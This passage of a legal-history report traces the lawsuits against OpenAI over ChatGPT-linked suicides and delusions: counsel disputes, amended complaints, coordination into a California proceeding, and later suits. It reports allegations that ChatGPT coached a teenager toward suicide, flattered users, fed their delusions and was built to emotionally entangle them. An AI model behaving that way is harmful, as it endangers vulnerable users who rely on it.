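The complaint lists nine lawyers, six from Edelson and three from TJLP (Jain, Sarah Kay Wiley and Melodi Dincer). Ali Moghaddas of Edelson signed it for all of them. Edelson's lawyers are listed first, which suggests the larger firm led the litigation. But TJLP maintained in the petition that it had been "involved in all aspects of the preparation and filing" of the original complaint.

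The joint announcement, the Tech Justice Law Project's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), also names Edelson first. It introduces Jain as co-counsel and credits the Center for Humane Technology with technical expertise. The Center says it consulted only at the launch of the case, when it advised the lawyers on chatbot design and handled much of the public messaging.

In the announcement, Edelson talked about what the firms would prove to a jury. Jain talked about OpenAI's safety tools, transparency and company culture, which she called "fundamentally broken", and about making AI products safer around the world. Reports on the day of filing, including Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) and Hendrix's *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2025), named both organizations as the family's counsel.

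Both lawyers gave interviews in the first days of the case. Edelson told Fortune (2025) that it would test whether OpenAI and Altman had rushed a dangerous product to market. Jain told Rolling Stone that she was "gobsmacked" that such conversations could go on for seven months. She told CBS that this was the first wrongful-death suit against OpenAI and, as far as she knew, the second over a chatbot in the United States. She suspected there were many more such cases.

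It is unknown how the two organizations shared expenses or would have shared a fee. Edelson takes its AI cases on contingency. The complaint also asks for attorneys' fees under a California statute on lawsuits that benefit the public, which could have let TJLP be paid without taking a share of the family's damages.

Edelson told Lawdragon in an interview published in January 2026 that "the key way to win is to keep the cases simple". He puts a chatbot that contributes to a death in the same category as a self-driving car that malfunctions and kills someone. Before taking a case, he asks whether a 70-year-old uncle would care about the harm.

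The original complaint also covers OpenAI's change of corporate structure, the board's brief removal of Altman in 2023, and the resignations of safety researchers. A plaintiff needs some of that history to justify punitive damages, which depend on what the company's leaders knew. For a jury, though, the main argument is that OpenAI knew its product was unsafe and released it anyway.

### The amended complaint and TJLP's exit

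Edelson sharpened that argument in the *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint*, filed on October 22, 2025. The complaint kept the same seven claims, and its new material came from the rules OpenAI had written for ChatGPT's behavior.

In the original version, the lawyers had described those rules as contradictory. ChatGPT was supposed to refuse self-harm requests but also to assume that users meant well, and the lawyers blamed the confusion on the rushed launch. In the amended version, they alleged that OpenAI had weakened the rules on purpose, in two steps:

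- On May 8, 2024, five days before GPT-4o came out, it replaced outright refusal with an instruction to let users feel heard and not to "change or quit the conversation".
- On February 12, 2025, it took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and told the model to "take extra care" instead.

The Raines said that after the second change Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day in April, and that messages with self-harm language increased tenfold. The timing fits their theory, but Adam was already ill, and the increases could reflect his worsening illness as well as, or instead of, the new rule.

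The family's lawyers told TIME (2025) that the amendment moved the case from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could raise damages. The original complaint had already accused Altman of deliberately bypassing safety protocols and asked for punitive damages, so the amendment was a change of emphasis.

The amended complaint lists the same six Edelson lawyers and nobody from TJLP, so the organization left the case between August 26 and October 22, 2025. The family's own lawyers gave the court this list, which makes a missing name stronger evidence here than in the commercial listing of Garcia's lawyers. The November 14 petition confirms that TJLP "is no longer counsel on the Raine matter".

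Between those dates, on September 16, Matthew Raine told a Senate subcommittee that ChatGPT had spent months coaching his son toward suicide, in testimony published as *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025). Edelson says it represented the family at the hearing, but that doesn't establish whether TJLP was still on the case.

In the petition, TJLP did not explain its departure or say whether the Raines, Edelson or TJLP itself had ended the arrangement. Edelson's later descriptions of the case do not mention TJLP's involvement.

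### Two claims to the same first case

TJLP and Edelson PC both now present the first wrongful-death suit against OpenAI as their own work. In its guide to AI lawsuits, Edelson PC (2026) claims to have filed the suit and does not mention TJLP. At one point the firm also takes credit for "the first wrongful death case against an AI company", which is wrong because Garcia had sued Character.AI ten months earlier. On its AI practice page, the firm says that it wrote the playbook because none existed when AI companies began hurting people.

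TJLP has the stronger argument. Garcia's case had already included the main product claims, the attack on humanlike design and the idea of suing executives personally, and TJLP was the only counsel in both cases. TJLP also shares credit more generously, naming Edelson as co-filer in its petition. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism was less careful in July 2026, when it wrote that Jain had filed the first wrongful-death cases against generative AI companies and mentioned neither Edelson nor SMVLC.

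The allegation that OpenAI removed its refusal rule entered the case after TJLP had left, and Edelson has a stronger claim to credit for it. The firm attributes the discovery to its technical investigations, but at least part of the evidence was public. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Relaxed Self-Harm Safeguards Before Suicide, Suit Says* (2025) traces the February change to a revision of the Model Spec, a public document in which OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave. Finding the change would have required comparing versions of the document.

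TJLP has made a similar claim. When OpenAI announced the retirement of GPT-4o, Jain said that "our lawsuits" had uncovered that the company knew early on about the model's dangers, according to *TJLP Statement on OpenAI Retiring Dangerous ChatGPT 4o Model* (2026). By then TJLP had other ChatGPT cases, so she may not have meant Raine. The original Raine complaint did allege that OpenAI knew of the dangers, but it relied on press reports and public remarks by former employees, not the company's internal documents.

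## The ChatGPT cases and the dispute over running them together, November 2025 to December 2026

TJLP sued OpenAI again on November 6, 2025, fifteen days after Edelson filed the amended Raine complaint without it. TJLP and SMVLC filed seven suits against OpenAI and Altman that day, four in Los Angeles and three in San Francisco. The Lanier Law Firm joined them in the suit brought by Zane Shamblin's parents.

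### Seven suits, mostly about adults

Four of the seven suits concern the suicides of Shamblin, 23, Amaurie Lacey, 17, Joshua Enneking, 26, and Joe Ceccanti, 48 (Tech Justice Law Project, 2025). In the other three, Jacob Irwin, 30, Hannah Madden, 32, and Allan Brooks, 48, sued for themselves over delusions they blame on ChatGPT. The Tech Justice Law Project says these delusions led to harms including involuntary commitment, debt and damaged professional reputations.

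The seven users came from Ontario and six states other than California, so the lawyers probably chose to file in California because OpenAI is based there.

The Character.AI suits had all been about minors, but in these cases only Lacey was under 18. That takes away some of the plaintiffs' easiest arguments. Parental controls and age checks would not have protected a 48-year-old, and a jury may expect an adult to recognize that a chatbot is flattering him. But if the theory works for adults, far more people could sue. The lawyers stressed that people had first turned to ChatGPT for ordinary help with recipes, research, work or school. Bergman said that OpenAI had designed GPT-4o to "emotionally entangle users, regardless of age, gender, or background".

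The firms also announced claims of assisted suicide and involuntary manslaughter. The suits are civil, but they use these criminal statutes to prove negligence. Under the doctrine of negligence per se, breaking a law meant to protect people can itself establish carelessness. All four death suits rely on California's ban on deliberately aiding suicide, and Shamblin's parents also invoke the manslaughter statute. The Raines had used the assisted-suicide law in their unfair-practices claim, which cannot produce damages as a negligence claim can.

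### The petition to coordinate

On November 14, eight days after filing their seven suits, the lawyers asked the Judicial Council, which oversees California's courts, to assign one judge to those suits and to Raine, a case TJLP had helped to start. The cases would then form a JCCP, as the social media cases had.

Their memorandum, filed in the Superior Court of California, relies mainly on the similarities between the cases. All eight concern GPT-4o and involve deaths and injuries in or after April 2025. The defendants are the same, except for the unnamed employees and investors in Raine. The plaintiffs also challenge the same features: memory, humanlike manner, flattery and constant availability. SMVLC and TJLP estimated that preparing for trial would require deposing at least 20 company personnel, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses. Without coordination, many of the same people might have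 to testify repeatedly.

The lawyers also expected OpenAI to open each case with the same challenge, probably under the First Amendment. Appellate courts had decided almost nothing on chatbot injuries, so judges in different counties could easily disagree. The lawyers thought it too early to judge the prospects of settlement, but argued that mass injury cases almost always settle after some kind of consolidation.

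California law favored the side seeking coordination. In *McGhan Medical Corp. v. Superior Court*, a trial judge had refused to coordinate about 600 breast-implant cases because the implants, makers, warnings and injuries differed. The appeals court overruled him, reasoning that shared preparation was still worthwhile and that the coordinating judge could separate out any truly unusual case. The eight ChatGPT suits appear more alike than those cases because they all concern the same version of one chatbot.

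SMVLC appears to have led this part of the work. Its name comes first on the cover and in the signature block, Marquez-Garrett supplied the supporting declaration, and one passage refers to "the undersigned law firm" as having filed all seven suits. Jain and Wiley of TJLP are listed next, then Rachel Lanier. Bergman still needed the court's permission to appear as an out-of-state lawyer. The division of work makes sense because SMVLC, unlike TJLP, had spent years in the social media JCCP.

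### OpenAI in favor, the Raines against

OpenAI, which had separately moved to pause the litigation, filed a brief supporting the petition. A defendant has reason to prefer one judge and one round of depositions.

Two plaintiffs, both Edelson clients, opposed it. They were Matthew Raine and First County Bank, which was acting for the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old Connecticut woman whose son killed her and then himself in August 2025. Her heirs sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December, alleging that ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her (Fortune, 2025).

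The court noted the opposition in its order but did not give the reasons for it, and Edelson does not seem to have explained them publicly. Any explanation is therefore a guess, but the two cases offer fairly strong grounds for objecting.

Raine was the oldest of the cases and was already progressing. The petitioners wrote on November 14 that OpenAI had not yet answered any complaint, but it answered the Raines' complaint eleven days later. Coordination would make the Raines, who had sued in August, wait while newer cases caught up. It would also give much of the common work to court-appointed lead counsel, perhaps including TJLP, which had recently left the Raines' legal team. In settlement talks, Edelson relies on OpenAI's fear of a first loss before a jury, and that fear would weaken if the strongest case were negotiated together with dozens of others.

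The Adams estate had a further argument because the petitioners wrote about injured users of ChatGPT, while the user in the estate's case was the son. The estate therefore has to establish that OpenAI owed a duty to someone he might harm. Microsoft was also a defendant. The petition predates the Adams suit by almost a month, and its claim that the cases had no appreciable differences fits that suit poorly.

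Lawyers who handle cases in bulk may also give each one less attention. As a small example, the petition lists a wrongful-death claim for Hannah Madden, who is alive, and gives two different ages for Enneking.

These objections are more about timing and control than about whether the cases have enough in common to be coordinated. After *McGhan*, the petitioners had the stronger argument on that legal question. The coordinating judge could still send Raine to trial first or treat the Adams case differently, but a plaintiff cannot count on either, and there was a real delay.

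### Twelve cases, or ten, or thirteen

The Judicial Council assigned a judge to consider the petition in December 2025, according to *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (Kerschner, Ross and Gibbons, 2026). Judge Stephen Murphy heard argument on January 30, 2026, and granted the petition in an order dated February 3. He recommended San Francisco as the site and stayed every case until a trial judge took over. The lawyers still had to negotiate in good faith over unfinished discovery responses, but they could not file discovery motions or continue their disputes over the complaints.

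Murphy's order covers twelve cases: the original eight, the Adams suit and three others that arrived in January. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) gives the same number but describes them all as wrongful-death suits, although Irwin's, Madden's and Brooks's are not. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) gives thirteen. The extra one is probably Taylor Rose Knowlton's suit, which the petitioners had put on an updated list but Murphy left out because he found no evidence of proper notice. By March, the Judicial Council had approved "an initial batch of 10", according to *California Court Coordinates 10 Product Liability Actions Involving ChatGPT* (Mealey's, 2026). It is unclear what happened to the other two.

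TJLP, which adopted the shorter name Tech Justice Law in 2026, welcomed the result. It wrote in its *Case Update*, published under the new name, that coordination would let the litigation deal more efficiently with "systemic claims" about how OpenAI designs and releases its chatbots. That is a natural aim for a nonprofit that wants to change an industry, though it is less clearly what a grieving family needs from its own lawsuit.

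Coordination also left some risk of conflicting rulings, because a JCCP covers only state cases. The estate of Adams's son is suing separately in federal court over the same deaths. OpenAI argued that the family was improperly forum shopping, but a federal judge let the suit continue on April 13, as The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reported.

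### Who leads the plaintiffs

There were about two dozen suits by the time of a hearing on July 24, 2026. In *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, Swift (2026) predicted years of litigation and reported that the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more suits.

In early August, Judge Ethan Schulman, who now oversees the proceeding, appointed four co-lead counsel, one liaison counsel and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs. Liaison counsel usually handles communication between the court and the plaintiffs' lawyers, and a steering committee shares the work under the leads. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported that the plaintiffs' side had jointly proposed this structure. Schulman told the lawyers to work together "without undue disagreement or delay" and said he would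 restructure the team if they did not.

Judges in large cases often give warnings like this, but these plaintiffs had begun by opposing one another in court, and no one was appointed to lead until six months after the coordination order.

Rachel Lanier is the only appointee whose name is widely known. When the proceeding had 19 suits, the Lanier Law Firm announced that she is one of the four co-leads. It is unclear who holds the other ten posts, or whether TJLP, SMVLC or Edelson PC has one. SMVLC would be an obvious candidate because it led the petition, but that does not establish that Schulman appointed anyone from the firm. The joint proposal may mean that Edelson had accepted the arrangement by August, or equally that the firms with most of the cases agreed among themselves.

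In mass litigation, courts commonly pay lawyers in leadership posts for shared work out of other plaintiffs' recoveries. A nonprofit without a post could keep its own clients but still have little say in which documents the plaintiffs demand or which case goes to trial first.

### TJLP's other partners

TJLP worked with a wider set of firms in 2026. The table combines the filings listed in Tech Justice Law's *Ensuring AI Safety*, the organization's October announcement (Tech Justice Law, 2026), and a count from *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

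| Filed | Plaintiff | Firms with TJLP |
|---|---|---|
| November 6, 2025 | Seven suits | SMVLC, with the Lanier Law Firm on Shamblin |
| June 11, 2026 | Mother of a ChatGPT user | SMVLC and Susman Godfrey |
| July 1, 2026 | Michael Lines, who survived a suicide attempt | SMVLC |
| October 14, 2026 | Family of Mathias Habib, 15 | SMVLC |
| October 14, 2026 | Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, in separate suits | McKool Smith |
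| October 14, 2026 | James Gates | Unclear |

The June and July dates are those of TJLP's announcements. The Lines suit seems to be the one Carroll (2026) described in *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt*, in which a man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking. The Gates suit may be one that TJLP publicized on October 26, in which a husband blames ChatGPT for his wife's delusions and her attempt to murder him.

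Bernard and Hendrix count a dozen TJLP suits against OpenAI before October, and the four new ones bring the total to sixteen. SMVLC was co-counsel in at least ten of them, far more than any other known partner. Susman Godfrey is another national trial firm. McKool Smith had already worked with SMVLC against Character.AI, so TJLP was partly drawing on SMVLC's contacts. But Hill and Works sued over what they describe as AI-induced psychosis, and their suits show that TJLP can bring a ChatGPT case without SMVLC or Edelson.

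The Habib suit again involved a child, Mathias Habib, who lived in Lebanon and died in April 2026. His family alleges that ChatGPT, unprompted, drew him into philosophical conversations that persuaded him life was suffering. His father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*).

The case also tests the petition's best argument, that every plaintiff used the same version of the same product. Mathias expressed suicidal thoughts in conversations in March and April 2026, after OpenAI had announced GPT-4o's retirement, so those conversations may have involved a later model. TJLP expects the case to join the JCCP, which it still describes as being about GPT-4o. As such cases arrive, that argument will become harder to make, though the company and the alleged design choices would still be common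 to all of them.

### Edelson's cases outside the proceeding

While TJLP added to the coordinated cases, Edelson filed a separate group. On April 29, 2026, it sued OpenAI in federal court in San Francisco over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in which eight people and the shooter died. Michigan Public (2026) reported seven suits on behalf of the families of people killed or injured. Edelson filed 30 more in September, according to The Guardian (2026).

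These cases depend more on what OpenAI's staff knew than on how ChatGPT talks. Edelson PC alleges that OpenAI's monitoring software flagged the shooter's account in June 2025, that a safety team found a credible threat and wanted to tell the police, and that leadership refused and only closed the account. In the September suits, the plaintiffs also allege that public-relations officials, including chief global affairs officer Chris Lehane, overruled the safety team. OpenAI disputes this account of its decisions, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). It has acknowledged that it did not alert the police.

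Edelson filed the April suits in federal court, which kept them out of the JCCP. It is unknown whether the firm chose that court for this reason. Edelson now has at least 37 suits over one event, so its objection to coordination was not about the number of cases. The plaintiffs in those suits have more of their central facts in common than the users in the JCCP do, because their cases all involve the same shooter, the same accounts and the same decision by OpenAI.

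Edelson also sued Google in March 2026 over a death linked to its Gemini chatbot. In April, Edelson filed what it calls the first AI-facilitated stalking case, against OpenAI.

### What came over from the social media cases

The ChatGPT cases' most direct links to the social media cases are their lawyers and procedure. Bergman, Marquez-Garrett and Rachel Lanier worked on both, and Lanier signed the petition a few months before she helped lead the K.G.M. trial team. The lawyers again chose California's state courts and asked for the same kind of proceeding. If Schulman follows the social media model, a few test trials will come before any general settlement.

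Those trials could be less informative because each ChatGPT plaintiff has a unique set of conversations, whereas Instagram's endless feed works in much the same way for everyone. OpenAI will argue over what those messages did to each person, so a verdict for one family may be of little use in estimating the value of the next family's claim.

The plaintiffs are also asking again for changes to the product. TJLP published a report called *Designing Technology Remedies* in May 2026. According to Tech Justice Law, Lacey's father wants court orders as well as damages. The Character.AI cases had shown that individual settlements are a poor way to get such orders. In the social media litigation, it was the states that got Meta to agree to change its platforms.

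States are now suing over chatbots too. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states sued on October 14, the same day as TJLP's four clients. Bernard and Hendrix found that many of the eight states' claims resemble those against Meta, including the allegations that OpenAI misled parents about safety and collected children's data without proper consent. TJLP issued a statement supporting the eight states. A state can seek changes for all its residents and doesn't have to prove an individual injury, so these suits may do more for TJLP's policy aims than its own cases.

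The private proceeding had grown to 33 suits by December 1, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). No trial date appears to have been announced, and no ruling by Schulman has been reported on whether ChatGPT is a product, despite the proceeding's official title, "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases". OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service. Judge Kuhl accepted a similar argument about social media in 2023 but still let the negligence claims go ahead. If Schulman agrees with her, the families would lose their strict liability claims, which do not require proof of carelessness, and would have to win on negligence, as K.G.M. did.
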